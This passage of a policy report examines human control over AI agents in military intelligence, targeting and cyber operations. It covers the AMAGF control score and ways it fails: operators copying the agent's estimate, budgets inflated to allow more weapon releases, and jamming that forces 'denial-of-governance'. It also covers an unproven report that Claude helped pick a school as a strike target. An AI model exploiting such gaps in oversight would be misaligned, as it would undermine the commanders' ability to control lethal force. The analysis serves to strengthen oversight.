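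In other respects, the human standards require more than the EGA. They separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and they prohibit stating both in the same sentence. An analyst could therefore write that the warehouse is almost certainly a command post, and state in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the reports may share an origin. The EGA's single confidence score cannot express that difference. The EGA also does not require alternative hypotheses. An agent that had to list other explanations for three matching reports might well include the possibility that all three came from one informant, which an analyst could then check.

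ODNI's standards and the EGA conflict over independence. ODNI forbids analysts to shape a judgement to suit a preferred policy, and an ombuds hears complaints from analysts who think someone has pressured them. Under the EGA, an operator who wants a strike can order the agent to agree. ODNI also expects analysts to tell their customers about significant differences between agencies, whereas under the EGA the agent's disagreement is reported only to the operator. Requirements for AI agents that analyse intelligence should therefore include ODNI's older standards as well as the EGA, and make the agent's dissent visible to whoever uses the assessment.

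### Does a person still judge?

Davidovic doubts that any such reporting can preserve human judgement in the kill chain. She identifies four features that make agents useful and argues that each takes decisions away from people.

*Initiative* means that the agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult someone. *Interpretation* means that a language model works out what the agent's instructions require, and the model is opaque and its output varies. *Goal-seeking* means that the agent breaks an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, so it may depart from what the commander meant. *Memory* means that past events change how the agent interprets new evidence. For example, it may raise its threat estimate for a quiet sector because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. Someone who sees the agent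 treat two apparently identical situations differently can't tell whether it had more information or made a mistake.

Draft texts at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum that negotiates on autonomous weapons, call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Governments disagree about what this involves, so Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of an ordinary explanation of why forces struck one target and not another. Data fusion and analysis usually provide much of that explanation. She concludes that if an agent does both, its use in lethal operations cannot meet the requirement.

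Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Diplomats increasingly count such control before deployment as human control. She agrees that people need not decide every step. But once the agent has set its own sub-goals and drawn on its memory, she thinks the developers' and commander's intentions are too remote from a particular strike to explain it.

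Real-time supervision looks more promising, and Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy some advocates of human control. But the agent makes so many choices that a supervisor would need another AI system to follow them, and that system would also have to interpret the evidence. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to oversee that second system.

Leaving the final decision to a person does not prevent errors caused by incomplete analysis. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi backed by video. The prosecutor charges an innocent person, mainly because of what the officer omitted.

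The EGA only partly solves the prosecutor's problem. Source tags list the evidence supporting a belief, so they would omit the alibi, which supports nothing the officer told the prosecutor. The agent would flag the alibi only if it contradicted information the operator had already supplied. To do better, the agent must also log the evidence it rejected and the sensors it chose not to use, and an analyst must have time to search that log. The EGA also doesn't limit the agent's initiative, so an agent could meet all five demands and still decide alone which trucks to stop watching.

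Some fixed rules about when to consult a person can work without a language model, although Davidovic argues that even these would need one to interpret them. For example, ordinary software can block any nomination that rests on fewer than two distinct origins, and Davidovic's own recommendations include components that no language model interprets. The protection is weaker if a language model fills in the tags that identify the origins, so people or simpler software should do this where possible.

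Her minimum can also be met to different degrees. Commanders have long relied on files that subordinates selected, but the selection was a human judgement and the commander could question whoever made it. An analyst who examines the raw footage behind an agent's nominations, and sometimes rejects them, restores some of that human judgement. Two days may be enough to do this for one warehouse but not for hundreds of targets. Davidovic's argument is therefore strong against rapid, high-volume targeting but much weaker against slow analysis.

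She thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting language models. Instead, she recommends new methods of testing and oversight, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns against treating nominal approval, which she calls "window dressing", as a safeguard.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

The value of human approval depends on how often reviewers catch errors. Reviewers may accept a machine's output without adequate checking (*automation bias*) or reject its advice even when it is reliable (*algorithm aversion*).

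*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment on this question in a military setting. Participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time. Among those who got AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for people with more familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar, which suggests that a little knowledge may encourage reliance. These figures combine good changes with bad ones, so they don't show how often the advice misled people.

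In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) come closer to providing an error rate. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

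Those percentages understate the risk because in many of the trials the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In a regression restricted to wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it, and the surveys were three years apart.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably much too high. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier pictures, and about 45% of all their trials came with AI advice, so they should have received advice on these pictures in roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis contains 1,592, so it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice and who had no reason to change it.

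An agent built on a language model might mislead reviewers more often than these experiments suggest. Participants saw only an identification from an "algorithm", whereas a language model also gives well-written reasons. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a policy paper from the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that fluent, confident writing makes a wrong recommendation harder to spot. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect on targeting decisions. Some indirect support comes from the redesigned display, which made reviewers more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

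An agent's good track record may lead reviewers to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same holds for intelligence agents, reviewers will be least alert when an enemy deceives a system that has been right for months.

### What happened in Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of software that recommends people as targets. Kahn and colleagues describe two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli forces used to generate target recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to investigative reporting that Küsters and Conradie cite, Gospel proposed sites for bombing, including the homes of junior operatives, faster than human analysts could. People had formal authority to approve or veto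 each strike.

Sources disagree about how much those people checked. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. They attribute how forces used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Küsters and Conradie cite the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, who said that only around 90% of the targets identified were legitimate military targets. Both papers rely on other people's accounts, so they can't settle the question.

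The conflicting claims about Lavender can be partly reconciled. If commanders accepted a confidence level at which one nomination in ten was wrong, reviewers would have had to catch about 100 errors in every 1,000 nominations, however long they spent on each. Human judgement would then help explain the strikes, but commanders would have been judging how many mistakes to tolerate rather than assessing each person on the list. Calibrated confidence would have given them a more accurate estimate of the error rate, but would not have stopped them from accepting it. Rules on weapon release therefore have to set limits that the EGA does not.

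Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. The reports of Claude's part in Maven don't reveal how much of the analysis the model did or how closely people checked it.

The most serious dispute concerns a strike on an elementary school on the first day of open US hostilities. Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. Küsters and Conradie write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, used within Maven, identified the school as a target. Claude's role is unproven, however, because they cite only a Substack post and a *Guardian* article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth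 is far more worrying.

Source tracing would record which source first marked the building as military, what the model did with that information, and what the reviewers saw. Investigators could resolve the question with that record, which is a strong reason to require source tracing even when targeting moves too fast for anyone to read the tags before a strike.

### A perfect score for copying

AMAGF's belief score is meant to show when an agent's assessment of events has diverged from its operator's, but in practice it can reward automation bias.

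In the warehouse example, the agent is 96% confident that the building is a command post. A careful operator suspects that the reports share an origin and enters 40%. With the maximum gap set at 1, the gap of 0.56 lowers the score to 0.44, which restricts the agent to reversible actions. A careless operator reads the agent's answer and enters 96%. There is then no gap, so the score is 1, and the mission continues as normal if the other components are healthy. Restricting the agent is the right response to the careful operator's doubts, but the restriction is needed more when the operator has simply copied the agent's answer.

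The cure is to record the operator's estimate before she sees the agent's. The system can then calculate the gap from two separate judgements, and it can also measure how far the operator moves:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (agent's estimate − first estimate)

If she begins at 40% and ends at 96%, w is 1 and she has adopted the agent's answer completely. If she ends at 54%, w is 0.25. A high w can be reasonable, because the agent may have had better evidence. But an operator whose w stays close to 1 in exercises where testers have made the agent wrong isn't providing a check. Because w is undefined when the operator's and agent's first estimates match, the system should also compare both estimates with the truth whenever it becomes known.

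The aircraft experiments also recorded people's answers before showing them the advice, and some people still switched to wrong answers. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't measure how much an independent first answer helps. The main reason to record one is that, without it, nobody can tell whether a person reached the same answer independently or copied the advice.

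Independence also has to extend to the evidence. An operator who reads the same three reports as the agent, in the same order, may reach 96% without any help from it. At least one reviewer should start from the raw material and know where each report came from. An office writing an assessment over several days usually has time for this. When an agent produces hundreds of nominations a day, an independent estimate for each is unrealistic. Commanders then have to either reduce the number of nominations or check only a sample. Checking a sample measures the error rate but does not protect the people on the rest of the list.

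### When the operator is wrong

Mandatory deference assumes that an operator's correction usually improves matters. Some military accidents fit this assumption and others do not. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Its automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice favoured its automatic settings. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues report that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress. An agent bound by the EGA would have had to accept the crew's view.

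Always deferring to the operator can cause many errors if the agent is generally the better judge. Suppose the agent answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the operator 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 26% of all questions, with the agent right on 18% and the operator on 8%, so always following the operator would give the wrong answer in about 69% of disagreements. But this calculation is a reason to follow the agent only when its average accuracy applies to the case at hand. An enemy can create cases where it doesn't by planting false reports, and the operator may know something that was never entered into the system.

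Sahoo recognises that an operator may be mistaken or compromised, and relies on the framework's detective measures to detect this. But deference interferes with the most relevant measure, because once the agent adopts the operator's confidence, the belief gap closes and the score rises whether or not the operator was right. To keep the disagreement visible, the agent should act on the operator's estimate but also keep its own, with the supporting evidence, and send both estimates to anyone who receives the assessment.

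The rules for overriding an agent should also depend on the direction of the override. In targeting, an operator who wrongly doubts that a building is military may let an enemy escape, which can lead to deaths later, but one who wrongly insists that it is military may kill the people inside. An override that lowers the agent's confidence in a target should therefore take effect at once, while one that raises it, or removes a warning about civilians, should need the agreement of a second person who has made an estimate without seeing the first operator's.

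## What control should be required when agents take part in conventional operations?

In conventional operations, an agent may both propose an attack and help carry it out, and the law of armed conflict then places duties on particular people. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but most states regard its main rules on attack as binding on everyone.

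An agent can help with these duties by counting the people entering a building, comparing the blast radii of two weapons, and warning that a school is nearby. It can't settle whether eight expected civilian deaths would be excessive, because the law has no formula for weighing lives against military advantage and leaves that judgement to the people responsible for the attack. The duty to cancel also continues after launch, so an attack that was lawful when the commander ordered it may have to stop ten minutes later. The law does not prescribe what a commander must see or how long she must have to think, so a control requirement would have to specify both.

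### Where a person can exercise control

Suppose a commander puts an agent in charge of six armed drones and orders it to stop rocket launchers from reaching a bridge before dark. She could control the attack at seven points.

| Point of control | What the commander could require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only launchers that match a tested profile | A farm vehicle matches the profile |
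| Area | Four kilometres of road with no villages | Civilians drive into the area |
| Duration | 40 minutes, then return | The situation changes within 40 minutes |
| Number of engagements | No more than two | Both are mistakes |
| Approval | A person confirms each target before release | The person sees only the evidence the agent selected |
| Supervision | An operator watches live video | Jamming, fatigue, too many drones to watch |
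| Abort | Drones break off within five seconds of the order | The weapon has left the drone, or the link is down |

The limits on target type, area, duration and number hold even if the enemy cuts the radio link, whereas approval, supervision and abort need a working link and an alert person. Tight limits also make supervision easier, because a commander who knows who is on four kilometres of road can rely on that knowledge for 40 minutes but not for a day. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a 2023 report in which the expert group at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) suggested limits on target types, duration and scope.

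An agent assigned to keep launchers from a bridge might decide that the best way is to destroy the fuel truck they depend on. Older weapons could not make such a decision, so they needed no rule against it. Ordinary software outside the language model should therefore enforce the agent's limits, as Sahoo proposes for the restrictions that follow a fall in the control score.

### What the US directive requires

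The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the most detailed public policy on these questions. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to use the weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements.

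Under those requirements, testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. After the weapon enters service, the armed service that owns it must monitor it for changes that require new tests.

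An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further intervention once activated, normally also needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they must verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that people can exercise the required judgement. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need.

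Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by intercepting materiel such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for agents. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected. Software may still find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, and decide when to fire. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

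If the commander's agent searches the road, discards 40 vehicles, and shows an operator one launcher to approve, the drones that attack it are semi-autonomous under this definition. They need no senior review, even though the agent did most of the selecting. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so an agent that only plans attacks for others to carry out may not be covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. This would address the main problem, but without limits on the definition, the same three officials would also have to review map displays and radio software. A workable limit would be to cover only agents that filter out possible targets before a person sees them.

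### What changed in 2026

Human Rights Watch writes in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon's January strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. The strategy may well have dropped the phrase from its own account of responsible AI, but the requirement is in Directive 3000.09, and later events imply that the directive remained in force. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 ordered the secretary of defense on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July.

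The strategy did change the pace, by setting a 30-day target for fielding new commercial models. Under the directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ substantially from those that officials approved, and any change must go through appropriate testing. Replacing the language model inside an agent could easily count as a substantial change. It is hard to see how officials could test such a weapon realistically and approve it twice in 30 days. They would have to decide that the change was minor, grant a waiver or miss the target.

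The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the revision by then, so some details of the 2023 text may no longer be in force. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, quoted the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned against shorter testing and weaker human judgement. Just Security argued that the revision should tighten the definitions instead.

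A good rule can also fail if the people who must apply it lack the time or training. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report in which the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. By February, the division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The principles are guidance from a 2021 memo, whereas the directive requires monitoring of the weapons it covers.

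### What states agreed in September

On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements are not binding, and the group deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The elements require control and human judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both. They include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. They also cover responsibility and accountability.

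Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, but blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the draft in the last days of the talks. The group deleted references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law.

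The last of these deletions matters a lot for agents. A commander can predict the effects of her six drones fairly well if they may attack only launchers, on four kilometres of road, for 40 minutes, even if she doesn't know why the agent chose one launcher before another. But if the drones hit a farm vehicle, investigators will need to trace what the agent observed and how it reached its conclusion. The remaining requirement to understand effects therefore helps more with preventing harm than with explaining it afterwards.

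The elements also share the American problem of the operator who approves an agent's choices. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded on the final day how the group understood an exception for a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group of targets themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This distinction is sensible and closely resembles the US one, but a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target would fall outside the definition however little that person knows.

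The elements are also open to interpretation on how much control they require. Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In its view, one of the control provisions allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits a person authorised earlier. Other states need not share that reading, but it is compatible with setting limits on target, area and time before launch.

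### The Red Cross and the states that want no new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would go further than the elements. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups would acquire them.

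The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many lawful targets are civilian objects that become military through their use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian service. A weapon may recognise the bus correctly but strike it an hour later, when it is no longer a lawful target. A tank rarely becomes a civilian object in that time. In the bridge example, the drones could attack launchers without further approval, but a person would have to select a civilian lorry carrying rockets as a target.

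The ICRC had also said that states must keep the provision on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The group did not adopt the safeguards the ICRC wanted to add. If Human Rights Watch's account is right, the group also left out the references the ICRC wanted to keep.

Russia holds that existing law is enough. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that there is no convincing case for further prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should decide on the forms and methods of human control. Austria's delegate replied that leaving the matter to many different national approaches could undermine the law. A Reuters report in ThePrint lists the United States with Russia among the opponents of new binding rules. There was some disagreement about whether control was already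 a legal duty. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair moved the control requirement from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part specific to autonomous weapons.

Russia is right that existing law bars commanders from launching indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But the law requires them to verify targets only as far as is feasible, which depends partly on the weapons their state has bought. If a state fields a weapon that leaves ten seconds to check a target, its commanders can argue that a longer check was not feasible. A specific rule would require the state to consider this problem before fielding the weapon.

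The ICRC's additions have drawbacks too. An enemy could move its rockets in civilian lorries to escape autonomous attack, and a small garrison could not leave automatic guns to hold off infantry at night. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature also doesn't help a machine recognise that a tank crew is trying to surrender or that a radar stands beside a hospital. This restriction is still the most useful of the proposed limits, because testers can check whether a system recognises a particular type of launcher but not whether it will correctly identify what a bus is being used for.

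### Testing a minimum control score

Sahoo does not specify a number for the minimum score in conventional operations. Suppose it is 0.6, the score below which AMAGF permits only reversible actions. Each drone has a budget of 5, and transmitting permission to release a weapon uses 1. If every other component of the score remains high and the agent takes no other irreversible action, the remaining budget determines the score.

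| Releases | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Normal |
| 1 | 0.8 | Elevated monitoring |
| 2 | 0.6 | Elevated or restricted, because the two bands share this value |
| 3 | 0.4 | Restricted or minimal autonomy |

After three releases, the agent may take only reversible actions, even though two units of its budget remain. If a score of exactly 0.6 counts as restricted, this limit applies after two releases. A commander who sets a budget of 5 and expects five releases will be surprised during an attack when the agent stops after two or three.

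She can get around this by setting a larger budget. If the agent may still act at exactly the minimum score m, then k releases require a budget B of at least

B = (k − 1) ÷ (1 − m)

Five releases therefore need a budget of 10, and twenty need 47.5. The minimum score does not limit how much force an agent can use, because the person it is supposed to constrain also chooses the budget. A separate limit on the number of engagements would be simpler and would work the way it appears to.

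A single score also can't serve both surveillance and attack. If moving to a new observation post counts as 0.04, then 50 moves lower the score to 0.6, the same as two weapon releases. The problem is more dangerous when the score measures the age of the operator's information. If the maximum time is set at 75 minutes, about the shortest setting that avoids elevated monitoring between checkpoints, the synchronisation score is still 0.6 when the last confirmed checkpoint was 30 minutes ago. Information that old may be good enough for watching a river crossing, but relying on it to attack the bus in the ICRC's example would be reckless, because the passengers could have changed twice in that time.

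A control score could still serve as a general alarm during a mission, but before each weapon release, software should separately check that a person or system has confirmed the target recently enough, that the abort order works, that the target is in the permitted area and of a permitted type, and that the agent has not used up its permitted engagements. A drone that failed this check could continue its surveillance. The maximum age of the confirmation would depend on the target, perhaps a few minutes for a launcher in an empty field and a few seconds for a vehicle that civilians might enter.

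### What the Patriot crews could not see

Two Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that human supervision can do little to prevent friendly fire. In March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The Patriot's software used criteria broad enough to cover many missiles that Iraq might not have had, and it classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery interrogated the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it lacked the wider picture that its headquarters could have supplied. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was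 coming straight at them, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

A person made that decision, but almost everything the crew knew about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to be checking, so watching the screen more closely might not have helped. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later said Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks, which did not come. The board counted nine ballistic-missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign.

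With those numbers, even a rare error is dangerous. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew trained mainly on real attacks would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

A control score would probably not have raised an alarm. The system did what its crew ordered, and the crew's understanding of the situation matched what the system displayed. Only the missing link to headquarters might have lowered the score, and only if the score counted headquarters as an operator. The best opportunities for control came before the aircraft appeared, through narrower classification criteria, safer return routes, a working link to headquarters, and a rule about when the battery could fire on a lone missile track.

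The directive exempts this broad type of weapon from senior review, but not from testing, provided that an operator supervises it and it intercepts materiel in defence of people. The exemption seems reasonable when the target is a missile and the operator can intervene. Both assumptions failed in the Tornado case because the weapon misclassified an aircraft as a missile, and that classification was the operator's main evidence. A supervised defensive weapon should keep its exemption only if exercises show that typical crews reject false tracks in the time available.

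### The military case for autonomy

Commanders have serious reasons for wanting weapons that can act without approval. The most immediate is that a drone that needs permission to attack becomes useless when the enemy jams its link, and links in Ukraine are often unreliable. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two reported cases. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that drones cut off from their communications had used onboard AI to identify and attack Russian soldiers. In July, Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had been fully autonomous, because it carried a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna.

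Neither account is independent, and a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selected its own victims, since someone could have chosen its destination before launch. If the reports are accurate, they illustrate both the appeal of the technology and the ICRC's fear of it.

Jamming is a good reason not to depend on live approval, but it doesn't justify attacks without limits. If the six drones near the bridge lose their link, they could still attack launchers for the rest of their 40 minutes, because the commander approved that type of target in that area. They should attack nothing else, and they should return when the time expires. Some enemy vehicles will escape as a result, and a commander who finds that unacceptable can send a crewed aircraft or move the radio relay closer.

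AMAGF is less suited to this problem. An agent that misses a checkpoint is limited to reversible actions, so an enemy with a jammer could disarm the whole formation. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance" and suggests concealing the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. But an enemy can jam the formation without knowing the threshold, and if the crew doesn't know it either, they can't predict when their weapons will stop working. That would be hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement that trained operators can readily understand the system.

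Missile defence is the strongest case for autonomy. A crew that had to approve every interceptor during a massed attack might lose the ship. The incoming missiles are military by nature and have nobody inside them, and the defended area is small. A person can still decide when to turn automatic fire on and off, and designers can restrict it to tracks with speeds and paths that no crewed aircraft could produce. For ambiguous tracks, like the one the Tornado produced, the system should wait for a decision from a person who has information from another source, even though waiting puts the crew at some risk.

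A drone swarm can find possible targets faster than one operator can properly review them. Suppose one operator supervises 60 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator would have to make 360 decisions an hour, with ten seconds for each and no breaks. Approving attacks at that speed would repeat the worst features of air defence, and many of the targets would have people in or near them. Commanders could instead let the operator select a particular enemy formation and leave the software to decide which drone attacks which vehicle. This works well for a column of tanks on an empty road but much less well in a town, where the software might treat a passing ambulance as part of the formation.

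Supporters of autonomy argue that machines do not panic or tire, and Russia's claim that machines can reduce harm is plausible for some tasks. Human Rights Watch argues that machines would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants or to recognise subtle signs of people's intentions. Both can be right, because recognising a missile launcher is very different from recognising surrender. Armed forces would have to test machines on each task under realistic deception, and compare them with trained soldiers who have the same information and enough time to use it. A machine that passes only the test for launchers should have permission to attack only launchers. If a person must still judge each target, the number of drones that may attack at once should depend on how many targets that person can properly examine.

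## What control should be required when agents carry out cyber operations?

An operator can usually see where a drone is and call it back, but an agent on a computer network may take thousands of steps while its supervisor reads one report. It may also affect machines that neither of them knew were connected. Sahoo asks for "robust safe-states" for cyber operations but does not explain what a safe state would be for software. That depends on whether the agent is defending, spying on or attacking a network.

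### The decision that needs a person

In *defence*, the agent works on its own side's network, and the main danger is that it disconnects something people need. A person should decide which systems the agent may cut off or change without asking, and can do so in advance with the people who use them. These systems could include a laptop in a supply office, but should not include the computer that schedules surgery at a military hospital.

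In *espionage*, the agent enters a foreign network to copy information. A person should decide whether to enter that network, because a network owner who discovers the agent can't tell whether it came to read files or to prepare sabotage. Fear of sabotage would be greatest on a network that serves nuclear forces.

In a *disruptive attack*, the agent disables, alters or deletes something. A person should choose the target, the effect and its duration after finding out what else depends on the target. Switching off a radar's control computer for one night is very different from destroying its software, and both are worse if the same network runs a clinic's power supply.

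Spying and sabotage often need the same access, so an agent that has entered a network to copy files may be a few steps away from deleting them. Moving from spying to sabotage should require a new human decision, and software outside the language model should withhold disruptive tools until a person approves the move.

The US Army's plans leave unclear whether a person or an agent would choose the target and the effect of an attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme to build agents that find and "neutralize" targets on enemy networks. Neutralising can mean disabling a target temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the project page says the tool "must operate with minimal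 human oversight", though operators can set triggers for what to attack and where. If the triggers name a machine and an effect, a person has made the main decision. If they only describe a type of threat, the agent may choose between a temporary outage and permanent damage. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

Army Cyber Command is more cautious with the agents it already uses. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that these agents check in with human teams daily and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Deciding task by task is sensible, provided the board also considers where the agent will do the task, because the same command may disconnect a laptop or a hospital server.

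### Why people can't approve every step

Lt. Gen. Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent would be roughly 60 times as fast. This is a commander's claim, not a published test, but even a much smaller gain would disappear if someone had to check every step at the officer's pace.

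Secrecy is another obstacle to human approval, because an agent inside an enemy network can ask for approval only by sending a message, which the enemy may notice. Help Net Security reports that the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE agents to communicate with their operators as little as possible.

An operator who approves 200 routine steps, such as copying a file or starting a program, may also fail to notice that together they lead into a clinic's network. It is more useful for a person to approve limits on which machines the operation may involve, what effects it may have and how long it may last. But these limits are hard to set because networks connect in ways that planners don't know about. Experts who spoke to Biddle warned that agents might pass through the networks of a water utility or a small business on the way to a target.

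### How Stuxnet and NotPetya spread

Two earlier attacks show how much built-in limits matter. Neither used an AI agent.

Security researchers identified Stuxnet in June 2010. The program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Stuxnet's designers limited its sabotage to equipment with a particular configuration, made each copy on a USB drive delete itself after infecting three computers, and set the program to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

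Even so, the security firm Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran. The expiry date came two years after the worm was discovered, too late to contain it. The restriction on effects worked much better than the restrictions on spread, since there is no public evidence that Stuxnet sabotaged equipment at other plants.

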